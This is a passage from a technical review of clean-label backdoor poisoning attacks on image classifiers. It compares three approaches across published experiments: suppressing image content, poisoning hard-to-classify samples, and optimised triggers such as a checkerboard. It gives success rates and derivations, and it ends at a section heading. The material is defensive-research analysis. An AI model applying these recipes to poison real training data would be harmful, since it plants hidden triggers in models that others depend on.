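In the clean-label test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this erasure raised the success rates of four different triggers by 110% to 229% on a VGG-16 network. These are relative increases, so a 229% rise means the rate slightly more than tripled. The starting rates were low, and Li and colleagues call their own methods' success rates in this setting poor. When they doubled the limit on the change to each pixel value from 8 to 16, on a scale of 255, the improvements exceeded 500%, but the noise was more visible. They did not measure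 how much of the content used by the victim's network was erased, so the evidence that any was erased is the rise in attack success.

The attacker in this test poisoned 500 images, as many as CIFAR-100 has in an average class. When Turner and colleagues poisoned an entire class, the network came to rely completely on the trigger. But Li and colleagues' training objective includes the whole clean dataset as well as the poisoned copies, so the network could still learn what the class looks like from the unmarked originals. They attribute the low rates to the poisoned images sharing their content and label with clean images, which hampers the learning of the trigger.

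Erasure also helped attacks with false labels, although the competition account predicts that it should hurt them. In the toy classifier, erasing the content of a mislabelled deer moves its score from −4 towards 0, which weakens the push on the trigger weight. Yet on a set of aerial photographs, where the poisoned images all came from one class and carried a false label, erasure with the higher noise limit raised one trigger's success rate from 33% to 47%. With the lower limit, the rate hardly changed when ordinary CLIP computed the noise, but it reached 53% with a version of CLIP tuned on aerial images. Suppressing the content more effectively apparently strengthened the attack, even though the content did not support the label.

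Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call entanglement. A network uses every available feature, so it may learn the trigger in combination with, say, a runway, and respond less to the trigger on a picture of a forest. Erasing the runway leaves the trigger as the main constant feature. On this view, suppressing the image content helps because that content differs between training and test, whether or not it competes with the trigger for the label.

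They support the idea by comparing three attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 1,000 poisoned images. The attack worked best when these images came from all classes, less well when they came from one class with a false label, and worst when they came from the target class itself. The drop from the first attack to the second suggests that a mismatch between training and test images matters even with false labels. They attribute the drop from the second to the third to competition. However, a network trained on mislabelled frogs at least learns to override frog features, whereas one trained on correctly labelled birds doesn't have to override any features. This difference could also contribute to the second drop.

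### A proof with suppression among its conditions

These attacks rest on intuition and trial. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, looked for conditions under which a clean-label trigger provably works. Their argument compares a network $G$ trained on clean data with a network $F$ trained on poisoned data. The trigger $P(x)$ may vary from image to image, and it has to meet three conditions:

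- On target-class images with the trigger, the clean network $G$ gives the correct class a low probability.
- The triggers for images of other classes are similar to those for the target class.
- The difference between $F$ and $G$ in the probability of the target class is about the same for the trigger alone as for the trigger on an image.

Suppose the target class is "bird". $F$ has fitted its training data, so it gives poisoned birds a high probability of "bird", while $G$ gives them a low one. The gap must come from what $F$ learned from the poisoned data. By the third condition, the gap is nearly as large when the trigger appears alone. By the second condition, the triggers for trucks resemble those for birds, so the gap is also large for a truck's trigger alone. The third condition then carries the gap over to the truck with its trigger, and $F$ labels the truck "bird". In simplified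 form, the resulting bound is

$$\Pr\big[\hat F(x+P(x)) \ne y_{\text{target}}\big] \;\le\; \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot \text{average training loss of } F\right)$$

where $\hat F$ is the class that $F$ predicts and $\alpha$ is the class poisoning rate. The $\tilde O$ hides constants and some further terms, which are small when the conditions hold well and the dataset is large.

The first condition is the competition account in mathematical form. If $G$ still recognised the birds with the trigger on them, $F$ could fit them without learning anything new. The theorem shows that the three conditions together are sufficient, but not that any of them is necessary, so it does not prove that an attacker must weaken the content. The third condition is also a strong assumption, because it requires the learned response to be much the same whatever picture lies under the trigger. The missing-practice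 explanation gives reason to doubt this. Yu and colleagues argue that the condition holds, under further assumptions, when the trigger is a "shortcut", a pattern so simple that a weighted sum of pixel values can separate marked images from unmarked ones.

Their own attack combines a shortcut with adversarial noise. To test the conditions, they poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images, trained a ResNet-18, and compared the attack with each part alone and with a fixed pattern of random noise. They measured suppression as the average loss of a clean network on the altered images. Guessing blindly among ten classes would give a loss of about 2.3.

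| Alteration | Largest change per pixel value (out of 255) | Clean network's loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 16 | 2.40 | 12% |
| Adversarial noise | 16 | 8.92 | 22% |
| Shortcut | 16 | 1.19 | 30% |
| Adversarial noise and shortcut | 16 | 6.53 | 93% |
| Random noise | 32 | 6.28 | 99% |
| Adversarial noise | 32 | 16.38 | 80% |
| Shortcut | 32 | 4.22 | 93% |
| Adversarial noise and shortcut | 32 | 14.65 | 99% |

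These success rates appear to include test images that already belong to the target class, so about 10% means no effect. At the lower limit, suppression achieved little without a consistent pattern, as did a consistent pattern with little suppression, but combining the two reached 93%. Yu and colleagues' test of Turner and colleagues' method is consistent with this. The method succeeded on 96% of images with its usual visible trigger, but on only 23% when they restricted the trigger to the lower limit.

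The jump from 30% to 93% probably overstates the effect of suppression during training. In Turner and colleagues' attack, the test image is an ordinary photograph with a trigger. In Yu and colleagues' attack, the adversarial noise is part of the trigger, so it also weakens the truck's features at test time. Adding the noise only to the training images would separate the two effects. In the bottom half of the table, random noise at the higher limit did as well as the purpose-built attack. A strong enough pattern can disrupt the clean network by itself, so a high loss does not show that the attacker intended or needed to weaken the content.

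Yu and colleagues also placed the triggers on blank images. With changes of at most 8 per pixel value and 500 poisoned images, ResNet-18 assigned 92% of the triggers on a blank background to the target class, but only 33% of real photographs with the trigger. They conclude that the network had learned the trigger and that its prediction depends on whichever features are stronger. That fits the earlier finding that faint triggers became effective at full contrast. But even a weak association could determine the class of a blank image. A clean network might also classify plain backgrounds as "airplane", the target class, and Yu and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

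### Removing the right features or adding wrong ones

An image can become hard to classify because it has lost features of its own class or because it has gained features of another. Only losing features makes an image "less informative". The loss values in the table suggest that adversarial noise also adds many features of other classes. A loss of 8.92 corresponds to a probability of about 0.01% for the correct class, far below the 10% of a blind guess, so the altered images contained strong evidence for wrong classes.

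Turner and colleagues do not treat this as a problem, and they attribute perturbation's advantage over blending to the added features. But those features change what their main result supports. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks learn readily from class patterns that people cannot see. To a network, a bird that carries the patterns of a deer is close to a deer labeled "bird", so the attack starts to resemble a dirty-label attack whose false labels are invisible to people. The two attacks also began to work at a similar number of images, about 75.

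Li and colleagues' method is a purer test of removing features, because it perturbs images toward equal class scores rather than toward a wrong class. Its success rates stayed low in the clean-label setting, although its noise limit allowed at least as large a total change as Turner and colleagues' did. This may mean that removing features helps less than adding contrary ones, but the datasets, triggers and surrogates all differed. A fair comparison would keep these and the noise limit fixed and change only whether the perturbation aims for equal scores or a wrong class, but none of the three papers makes one.

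## Second response: poison the images that are hardest to classify

Every large class of photographs contains some that are hard for a network to classify, such as a bird half hidden by leaves or an aeroplane seen from an odd angle. An attacker can look for these images instead of manufacturing them. Gao and colleagues, who proposed poisoning hard samples, add the trigger to the chosen photographs and make no other changes to them. In the toy classifier, a hard sample with a score of +0.5 raises the trigger weight to 4 about 30 times as fast as an easy image with a score of +4. The choice of images could therefore matter a great deal even if nothing else about the attack changes.

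Selection is also a cleaner test of the competition account than perturbation. Selected photographs keep their natural content, whereas adversarial noise removes features of the right class and adds features of wrong ones. If a network learns the trigger better from one set of photographs than from another of the same size, the difference must come from some property of the photographs, because the trigger and labels are the same in both sets.

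A class contains only a limited number of hard images for the attacker to poison. Selecting images doesn't make them harder to classify, so each additional image is easier than the ones already chosen.

### Measures of difficulty

Gao and colleagues rank the target class with a surrogate model trained on the whole clean dataset. They use three measures, which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, define and compare. One is the loss of the trained surrogate on the image. Another is the gradient norm, the length of the vector of derivatives of that loss with respect to all the surrogate's weights:

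$$\lVert \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x), y)\rVert_2$$

One measure is how strongly an image would still change the model in one training step. Another counts forgetting events, which occur when the surrogate misclassifies an image it had classified correctly earlier in training.

Forgetting events are counted over the whole of training, while loss and gradient norm are measured at a single point. This probably matters because a network trained for long enough fits nearly all its training images, including the hard ones. The final losses may then be too small and too similar to rank the images well, but the number of forgetting events still differs between them.

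Researchers first applied forgetting events to dirty-label backdoor attacks. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022), Xia, Li and colleagues counted how often a network forgot each poisoned image while learning the backdoor. They then removed poisoned images, starting with the least forgotten. Removing up to 40% barely lowered the attack success rate, because the network had never forgotten any of the removed images. The later *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that about 62% of poisoned images were never forgotten, and it also treats the often-forgotten ones as the most important to the backdoor.

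Those counts come from images that already carry a trigger and a false label. Gao and colleagues instead count forgetting events on clean images, so their count reflects how hard the content is to classify under its true label.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Wicked Oddities*, use a fourth measure, the EL2N score (for "error L2-norm"). Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite introduced it in 2021 to find important training examples early in training. If $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities that a network predicts and $y$ is the correct answer, with 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, then

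$$\text{EL2N}(x) = \lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2$$

EL2N is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the class scores, so it measures how large a correction the image produces at the network's output. Unlike the loss, it also depends on how the network distributes probability among the wrong classes. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5. The loss is 0.69 however the remaining probability is distributed, but EL2N is 0.71 if the remainder all goes to one wrong class and 0.53 if it is spread evenly over nine.

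Computing any of these scores requires a model that can already tell the target class from the others. Nguyen and colleagues consider an attacker who supplies only the target class and has no images of the rest. They pass each image through a network pretrained on other data, which turns it into a list of features $z$, and average the image's distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours in the same class:

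$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{z^\top z_i}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert}\right)$$

An image scores high if it resembles few others in its class. Nguyen and colleagues assume that such an image is also hard to learn, since a network classifies by the features that members of a class share, but this assumption is only partly right. Over one CIFAR-10 class, the correlation between this score and EL2N was 0.50, so each accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other.

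### How much the choice of images matters

Nguyen and colleagues first tested whether attack success rises steadily with difficulty. They attacked a ResNet-18 by poisoning 10% of a CIFAR-10 class with SIG, a trigger that adds a wave pattern to the whole image. They tried four sets of images, which were harder than 0%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the class, respectively. The attack success rate rose with difficulty, whether they ranked the images by EL2N or by distance in feature space.

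The gain was largest for a BadNets patch. With 500 poisoned images, again 10% of the class, choosing the most isolated images instead of random ones raised the attack success rate from 45% to about 92%, whether the pretrained network had learned its features with or without labels. With features learned without labels, the 250 most isolated images gave a higher success rate (86%) than 1,000 random ones (78%). Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 94% and 95% throughout.

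Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison, also with 500 poisoned images (1% of CIFAR-10). The table shows both groups' results for the patch and for Blended, a trigger that mixes a faint picture into the whole photograph.

| Source | How the 500 images were chosen | Patch | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | At random | 37% | 53% |
| | Highest loss | 53% | 59% |
| | Largest gradient norm | 53% | 58% |
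| | Most forgetting events | 72% | 71% |
| | Forgetting events, weighted by the classes confused | 82% | 82% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | At random | 45% | 38% |
| | Highest loss | 88% | 58% |
| | Most isolated, features learned without labels | 92% | 53% |
| | Most isolated, features learned with labels | 92% | 61% |

Every selection rule beat random choice for both triggers. (For the most isolated images with the Blended trigger, Nguyen and colleagues print 66% in their comparison with Gao and colleagues' method, but that is their result for 20% of the class. At 10%, selection by loss did slightly better than isolation in features learned without labels.)

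The two groups got different results for loss. With the patch, it added 16 percentage points in one study and 43 in the other, though both used the same dataset and the same number of images. The patches may not have been identical, and a surrogate trained for longer would produce less informative losses. Whatever the reason, Wu and colleagues' weak results for loss don't show that it is a poor measure in general.

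Selection made the biggest difference with triggers that people can hardly see. For one of them, Wu and colleagues reduced the blue channel, to which the eye is less sensitive, to a few shades. This trigger had a success rate of 1% when they poisoned random images and 74% when they poisoned the images with the most forgetting events. The trigger was the same in both cases, so a network can learn it even though it failed on random images.

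Choosing easy images had an equally strong opposite effect. When Nguyen and colleagues applied the *Narcissus* trigger to 25 CIFAR-10 images, the attack success rate over three runs averaged 13% with easy images, 56% with random ones and 90% with hard ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the rates were 2%, 90% and 96%. A random set always includes some hard images, and in the toy classifier each of these initially pushes the trigger weight about 20 times as strongly as an easy one. So a few hard images may account for much of a random set's success.

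### Does it help to confuse the network with many classes?

Wu and colleagues argue that counting forgetting events ignores which wrong classes the surrogate chooses when it forgets an image. They prefer images that the surrogate confuses with a wide range of classes, a property they call category diversity. Adding category diversity to the forgetting count raised the patch's success rate from 72% to 82%.

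The scoring rule favors unusual mistakes, which isn't quite the same as favoring varied ones. It gives each wrong class a weight, which is lower the more often the surrogate chooses that class across all target-class images. Each forgetting event adds the weight of the class that the surrogate chose to the image's score. An image that the surrogate repeatedly mistakes for a single unusual class can therefore outrank one that it mistakes for several common ones.

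The weights behind the 82% result also change the ranking very little, because they depend on the logarithm of the number of confusions. Suppose the surrogate misclassifies birds as aeroplanes 5,000 times during training and as each of the other eight classes 500 times. The weights are then 0.85 for aeroplanes and 0.89 for the rest, so the new ranking would mostly reorder images with nearly equal counts. A linear version of the rule gives weights of 0.44 and 0.94 in the same example and changes the ranking far more. But with linear weights the patch succeeded on only 69% of images, slightly less than with the plain count.

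This makes it doubtful that variety produced the whole 10-point gain. Some of it may come from differences between training runs, which the comparison doesn't measure. In a separate experiment with 3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the plain count gave 53% and the combined rule 56%. Wu and colleagues also tried four weightings and highlighted the best one for each trigger, which makes the combined rule look better than it is.

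The evidence is stronger in other experiments. On CIFAR-100, with a fifth of the target class poisoned, the patch attack's success rate rose from 59% with the plain count to 80% with linear weights. For Blended on CIFAR-10, three of the four weightings beat the plain count by 11 to 14 points, though the advantage was smaller when the blended picture covered only part of the image. Variety may well help, but choosing hard images over random ones makes a much larger and more consistent difference than the choice of difficulty measure.

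### Difficulty or something that comes with it

These experiments vary which photographs carry the trigger, but photographs that differ in difficulty also differ in other ways. A photograph of a bird may be hard to classify because the bird looks like an aeroplane, because the picture resembles no other in its class, or because it is mislabelled. Poisoning a mislabelled photograph accidentally adds a dirty-label example to an attack meant to be clean-label.

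Resemblance to another class is the most problematic of these possibilities for the competition account, because the missing-practice explanation also predicts that such images will help. A bird that looks like an aeroplane gives the network practice at letting the trigger override the content, just as a bird with added traces of a deer does. High loss, high EL2N and frequent forgetting all indicate that a model favours some wrong class, so selecting images that rank high on these measures increases both difficulty and practice. An advantage for images that the surrogate confuses with many classes would fit the practice explanation particularly well, because the trigger must later override the content of images from every other class in the dataset.

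Nguyen and colleagues give a different reason that leads to the same prediction. In their view, a hard image, like a mislabelled one, lacks the features that the rest of the target class shares, so the network relies on the trigger instead. But an image can lack the features of its own class without having those of another, and their experiments don't distinguish between these two cases.

Unusualness is easier to examine separately, because Nguyen and colleagues also used CLIP to rank images in two ways. One ranking used an image's distance from other images of its class, as before. The other used how poorly the image matched the text of its class label, which is closer to a direct measure of weak image content. With 10% of a CIFAR-10 class poisoned, choosing the poorly matching images gave a higher success rate than choosing the distant ones for all three triggers.

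| Trigger | Random images | Isolated images (CLIP) | Images that match the label poorly (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 45% | 76% | 88% |
| Blended | 38% | 43% | 51% |
| SIG | 61% | 65% | 72% |

This comparison uses the same pretrained network throughout, and it suggests that weak content matters more than rarity alone. It isn't decisive, because in most cases isolated images chosen with other pretrained networks did as well as the poorly matching ones or better. CLIP's image features may just be a poor guide to which pictures are unusual.

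Another test varied the number of neighbours $k$ in the distance score. A small $k$ selects images with no close neighbours, while a $k$ as large as the class selects images far from the class as a whole, even if they form their own cluster. For SIG, the success rate was 82% at $k = 5$ and 77% at $k = 5{,}000$, against 61% for random images. Nguyen and colleagues also list 75% at $k = 10{,}000$. The class has only 5,000 images, so $k = 5{,}000$ and $k = 10{,}000$ should select the same ones, and the gap between their results suggests that differences of two or three points mean little. Distance from the class as a whole accounts for most of the gain, and having no close neighbours adds a few points at most.

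Traffic signs provide a rough test of whether an image's absolute difficulty matters, because the hardest 10% of images in an easy dataset may still be easy. Networks classify the German traffic signs in GTSRB with about 99% accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues poisoned the most isolated tenth of a GTSRB class, the patch's success rate on a ResNet-18 rose only from 6% to 11%. Under the competition account, the gain should be small when even the hardest images are easy, but it may also be small because features learned from ordinary photographs rank traffic signs badly.

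The images may have been ranked poorly, because selection sometimes did harm on this dataset. In one version of the method, Nguyen and colleagues trained a surrogate to distinguish the target class from many classes of unrelated photographs, then chose the images with the highest loss. On a VGG-19 network, the Blended and SIG attacks both did worse with these images than with random ones at every poisoning level. An image that is hard to distinguish from a church or a garbage truck is not necessarily hard to distinguish from another traffic sign. Difficulty in the victim's own task seems to be what matters, which is consistent with both the competition account and the practice explanation.

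One result from Wu and colleagues suggests that selecting images by properties other than difficulty can produce a similar gain. They chose images by how closely they already resembled the trigger, regardless of how hard they were to classify. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this made almost no difference for the patch (a 20% success rate for random images, 21% for selected ones). With 2.5% poisoned, the success rate rose from 34% to 70%, close to the 73% they obtained by selecting hard images. They suggest that the resemblance weakens the competition between the trigger and the features of the class. The chosen images might also have been unusually hard, but Wu and colleagues give no loss or forgetting counts for them.

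### The opposite pattern with false labels

If unusual images were simply better carriers for a trigger, they should also help when the labels are false. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a contrast, but it studies only dirty-label attacks and treats clean-label selection as a different problem. Its numbers are therefore not comparable with those above, though the direction of the effect is still informative.

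They argue that when an attacker can poison very few images, those images should represent the full range of available images. Their method groups the images from all the other classes by their features in a pretrained network, with one group per image to be poisoned, and picks the most typical image in each group. They call this feature coverage. With 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and a BadNets patch, feature coverage gave an average attack success rate of 98% over five runs, compared with 81% for random selection and 86% for selection by forgetting events. Results varied enough between runs that the last two methods are hard to tell apart.

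Yang, Chen and colleagues also tried a rule called k-center, which ensures that no available image is too far from a selected one. It may therefore use many of its few choices on rare images in sparse regions. Its success rate was about 51%, far below that of random choice. But in *Wicked Oddities*, where the labels were correct, images from sparse regions roughly doubled the patch's success rate.

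They then ran the kind of controls that the clean-label comparisons lack. Random images with the same mix of original classes did 11 points worse than coverage, so the mix of classes doesn't explain the gain. Taking a random image from each group instead of the most typical one lowered the result by 7 points, and applying the method separately within each class lowered it by little more than 1 point. Both the spread of the images and their typicality therefore seem to matter when labels are false.

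The competition account can explain why typical images help in one setting and hurt in the other. The content of a typical deer image strongly supports the label "deer" and strongly conflicts with the label "bird", while an odd deer supports "deer" less and conflicts with "bird" less. In both settings, the useful images are those whose content least supports their label. This describes a hard sample better than "unusual" does, and it explains why an image's difficulty depends on its label as well as its appearance.

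Yang, Chen and colleagues attribute their results to coverage rather than to conflict with the label, and coverage is also a plausible cause. The trigger has to work on test images from nine classes, and 20 rare images give the model little information about how to respond to it in ordinary ones. Nguyen and colleagues' patch experiments on CIFAR-10 used at least 250 images, all from one class, so the number of images may account for part of the reversal. A comparable clean-label control would choose several sets of bird images with the same spread in feature space but different losses under the label "bird". If the attack's success tracked the loss, variety could not explain it. A further control would match the sets on loss and vary how much the birds resemble some other class, which would separate the effect of difficulty from that of training the model to override contrary features.

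## Third response: make the trigger stand out from natural images

Attackers who weaken the image content or pick hard samples treat the content as the obstacle. But the early triggers may also have been poor features to learn. A few pixels in a corner, or a faint pattern that changes from one image to the next, gives a network little to learn from, whatever the label is. If that is the main problem, an attacker can leave the photographs unchanged and look for a better trigger. Guo and colleagues list strong, purpose-made triggers as a separate approach from suppressing the content.

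ISSBA's faint per-image patterns failed even with false labels. Image content can't help a network fit a mislabelled image, so this failure already suggested that a trigger needs to stand out from natural images. On a set of about 12,500 photographs of public figures, *Narcissus* reports a success rate of 0% for a full-contrast BadNets patch on three falsely labelled photographs, and almost 100% for a purpose-made trigger on three correctly labelled ones.

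### From a sine wave to optimised triggers

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, were among the first to attack with correct labels, and they concentrated on the trigger. They reasoned that a network should be able to detect the trigger with much the same features it uses for clean images, so the right signal depends on the images. For MNIST they chose a ramp, a background that brightens very gradually from left to right. The digits sit on a nearly uniform dark background, so the network can detect the ramp although people hardly see it. In photographs of German traffic signs the texture hid the ramp, so they replaced it with a sine wave across the width of the picture. Later papers call the sine-wave trigger SIG.

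When Barni and colleagues added the ramp to 40% of a digit's training images, the attack success rate was between 69% and 91% for four target digits. At 20%, it was between 23% and 77%. With the sine wave on 20% of a traffic-sign class, the rates ran from 26% to 73% at the weakest test setting and from 78% to 93% at the strongest. These rates overstate the attack's overall success because they average only the seven classes, out of 15, on which it worked best. Poisoning more of the class barely raised them. Barni and colleagues concluded that the network had learned the signal, but that it often took a strong one to change the network's decision. They estimated that keeping the labels correct requires about ten times as many poisoned images as changing them, and left the search for the best signal to others.

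*Narcissus* hands that search to an optimiser. Its diagnosis is that earlier triggers were arbitrary patterns with no connection to the target class. It looks for one fixed pattern $\delta$, within a limit $\Delta$ on the pixel changes, that makes a surrogate model $f_{\text{sur}}$ even more confident about images $D_t$ that already belong to the target class $t$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \sum_{(x,t) \in D_t} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\, t\big)$$

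With 25 poisoned bird images in CIFAR-10, or 0.5% of the class, the attack success rate was 97%. Three clean-label attacks with arbitrary triggers reached 1% to 3% with the same number of images, and they passed 90% only when about 70% of the class carried the trigger. Even a patch with false labels reached only 88%.

The toy classifier does not easily explain this success. A pattern that makes birds look more like birds raises a poisoned bird's score, so training should push the trigger weight up less than usual. One possible explanation is that the trigger adds to features the network already learns from clean images instead of competing with them. If ordinary birds contain traces of the pattern, thousands of clean images help train the network's response to it. *Narcissus* makes the related point that its trigger contains features as persistent as the natural features of the class.

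A less interesting possibility is that such a pattern would fool even a network that had never seen a poisoned image. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested for this directly. It trained a trigger generator in alternation with a surrogate model that learns from images carrying the current triggers, so that the generator adapts to what a poisoned model learns. The first version's triggers sent 91% of images to the target class in models trained without any poisoning, which made them ordinary adversarial perturbations. The researchers then penalised the generator whenever a clean model misclassified an image with the trigger. The success rate was then 6.6% without poisoning and 97.7% with it, so the victim model had learned nearly all of its response from the poisoned images.

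That result used 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, half of the target class, and changed no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 255. In the same comparison, the sine wave changed pixel values by up to 25 and reached 69%, while a BadNets patch at full contrast reached 5%. Wu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues obtained 37% and 45% with a patch on only 500 random images, so the patch or the training must have differed. Still, a far fainter trigger clearly did better than the patch, even though Huynh and colleagues had not separately weakened the images' content.

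### Where optimised triggers fall short

Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023), in *Silent Killer*, found that an optimised trigger could still work poorly for some pairs of classes. They used a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern computed to push images of one class into another, and added it to 600 correctly labelled MNIST digits. The success rate averaged 79% over all 90 pairs of digits, but was only 25% for turning a 3 into a 1 and 27% for turning a 0 into a 4. Earlier work had reached 96% to 100% on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of trigger but false labels.

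They suspect that in the failed cases the network could easily find the digit's own features, so it reached a low loss without using the trigger. This is the competition account applied to a trigger designed to be effective. They did not measure how easy each digit was. If an easy target digit were the whole cause, other attempts to produce a 1 or a 4 should also have failed, but they single out only these two pairs.

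Altering the poisoned images as well as optimising the trigger raised the MNIST average to 97%. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it raised the rate from 82% to 91%. The alteration changes each image so that training on it moves a surrogate's weights in the direction that would teach the surrogate to assign source-class images with the trigger to the target class, rather than simply weakening the image's content. The correctly labelled images therefore imitate the effect of falsely labelled ones. This would help whether the content was competing with the trigger or the network lacked practice at overriding content. Lederer and colleagues also chose images with large gradients, so some of the gain may come from using hard samples.

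Their work and three other papers include results for *Narcissus* on CIFAR-10, and the spread is a warning about any single success rate:

| Who ran the attack | Poisoned images | Largest change in training (out of 255) | Largest change at test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Narcissus* | 25 | 16 | 48 | 97% |
| Huynh and colleagues | 25 | 16 | 16 | 48% |
| Lederer and colleagues | 500 | 16 | 16 | 59% |
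| Huynh and colleagues | 2,500 | 10 | 10 | 89% |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |

The target classes and training settings differ, and Lederer and colleagues count only images from one source class at a time. Even so, much of the original 97% seems to depend on tripling the trigger's strength at test time. Without the tripling, an optimised trigger on 25 images works well but not overwhelmingly.

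### Measuring how far a trigger stands out

*Narcissus* and *COMBAT* find their triggers numerically but don't explain what makes a pattern learnable. Yang and colleagues propose an answer in *Checkerboard*. The poisoned images all share the trigger, while the natural content that supports their label varies from image to image. The trigger should therefore produce a shift that is large compared with the variation among natural images.

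To measure this, treat an image as a list of pixel values $x$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each pixel varies and how strongly pixels vary together. Adding a fixed pattern $\delta$ at strength $\alpha$ to every image moves the average image by $\alpha\delta$ and leaves the covariance unchanged. A simple detector multiplies each pixel by a weight from a list $w$ and adds up the results. The Fisher discriminant ratio measures how well this detector separates marked from unmarked images. It divides the squared gap between their average outputs by the sum of the two variances:

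$$\frac{(\alpha\, w^\top \delta)^2}{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

The best detector has $w$ proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and putting this into the ratio gives

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

At a fixed strength, then, the score to compare is $\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$.

Two neighbouring pixels are enough to see what it does. Suppose each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. Then

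$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Brightening both pixels by 1, the shift $(1, 1)$, scores $0.2/0.19 \approx 1.05$. Brightening one and darkening the other, the shift $(1, -1)$, scores $3.8/0.19 = 20$. Both shifts change each pixel by the same amount, but the second scores higher because natural pixels tend to brighten together. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.95, so the first shift, which changes the sum by 2, moves it about one standard deviation. Their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so the second shift, which changes the difference by 2, moves it about four and a half. The first shift would need 4.4 times the amplitude to match the second's score.

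The same reasoning explains what Barni and colleagues found by trial. A ramp changes neighbouring pixels almost equally, like $(1, 1)$, so it blends into the gradual changes of a photograph but stands out on the blank background of a digit. Yang and colleagues assume a simplified model of natural images in which each pixel is directly related only to the four pixels beside, above and below it, and they require the same pattern in all three colour channels. They prove that the highest-scoring pattern under these conditions is a checkerboard, in which each pixel's value changes in the opposite direction to its neighbours'.

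In the toy classifier, a more distinctive trigger corresponds to a detector output $t = k$ instead of $t = 1$. The push on the trigger weight is then $k$ times as strong, and each unit of weight also adds $k$ times as much to the score, so the trigger has the same effect in $1/k^2$ of the time. If $k^2$ grows with the score of the pattern, replacing $(1, 1)$ by $(1, -1)$ cuts the time on easy, correctly labelled images from 2,930 units to about 154, compared with 92 for a hard sample. A better trigger can thus make up for most of the difference between easy and hard images, at least when the network has a good detector for it, but a real network also has to learn that detector.

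### What 20 images achieved

Yang and colleagues added the checkerboard to 20 randomly chosen aeroplane images in CIFAR-10, or 0.4% of the class, and changed no pixel value by more than 10. The attack success rate on a ResNet-18 averaged 95.7% over five runs. It was above 90% whichever of the ten classes was the target. With a single poisoned image, the success rate was 74%.

Models trained without poisoned images assigned 5.2% of the images with the checkerboard to the target class, aeroplanes. Their ordinary errors would account for only about 0.7% if spread evenly, so the pattern itself causes the network to classify some pictures as aeroplanes. The remaining 90 points come from training on the poisoned images.

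This result is also the hardest so far to reconcile with the missing-practice explanation. The trigger appeared only on correctly labelled aeroplanes, so during training the network never saw a trigger and an image that pointed to different classes. Yet the trigger overrode the content of almost every cat, ship and truck in the test set. Lack of practice may still matter for weaker triggers, but it can't be a general barrier.

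On the same 20 images and with the same limit on pixel changes, the sine wave and *Narcissus* stayed below 1%, *COMBAT* reached 6%, and the attack of Yu and colleagues reached 10%. Most of these methods weren't built for so few images. With 500 images and each method's own published settings, Yang and colleagues report 92.5% for the sine wave and 93% for Yu and colleagues' attack. The 92.5% may be too high, because Nguyen and colleagues had measured only 61% for the sine wave on 500 random images. Still, a trigger that doesn't stand out from natural images seems to need more poisoned images, but it doesn't fail outright.

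Yang and colleagues ran a comparison in which only the pattern changed. To help assess whether the separability score explains the checkerboard's success, the table adds each pattern's score under their simplified model. The score is calculated from the contrast between neighbouring pixels and scaled so that the checkerboard scores 1.

| Pattern on 20 images | Relative score | Attack success rate |
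|---|---|---|
| Random noise | about 0.17 | 0.6% |
| Random light and dark dots | about 0.5 | 4% |
| Checkerboard of 2×2 blocks | about 0.5 | 34% |
| Horizontal stripes | 0.5 | 58% |
| Vertical stripes | 0.5 | 84% |
| Checkerboard | 1 | 96% |

The best pattern has the highest score and the worst has the lowest, but four patterns in between have nearly the same score and their results range from 4% to 84%. Something besides contrast with the neighbours must matter, and regularity is a good candidate. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so a single filter can detect a repeating pattern anywhere in the image, whereas random dots look different at each position.

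A second comparison is stronger evidence against the score, because it suggests that a pattern can be very unusual statistically and still be hard for a network to learn. Yang and colleagues computed the actual covariance of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and searched numerically for the pattern with the highest $\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$. When the search could vary the colour channels separately, the resulting pattern succeeded on only 10% of images, compared with 93% when it had to change all three channels together. The first search covered every pattern available to the second, so it should have found a score at least as high, although neither search guarantees the true maximum.

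Yang and colleagues restricted the trigger to brightness because they thought unusual colour shifts do not necessarily give networks a stable spatial cue. They also treat how to construct a distinctive pattern as separate from whether a victim model learns it, which they leave to experiment. The score is best used to compare patterns of a kind that networks readily detect, and does not by itself predict what a network will learn.

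### Why amplitude alone does not decide it

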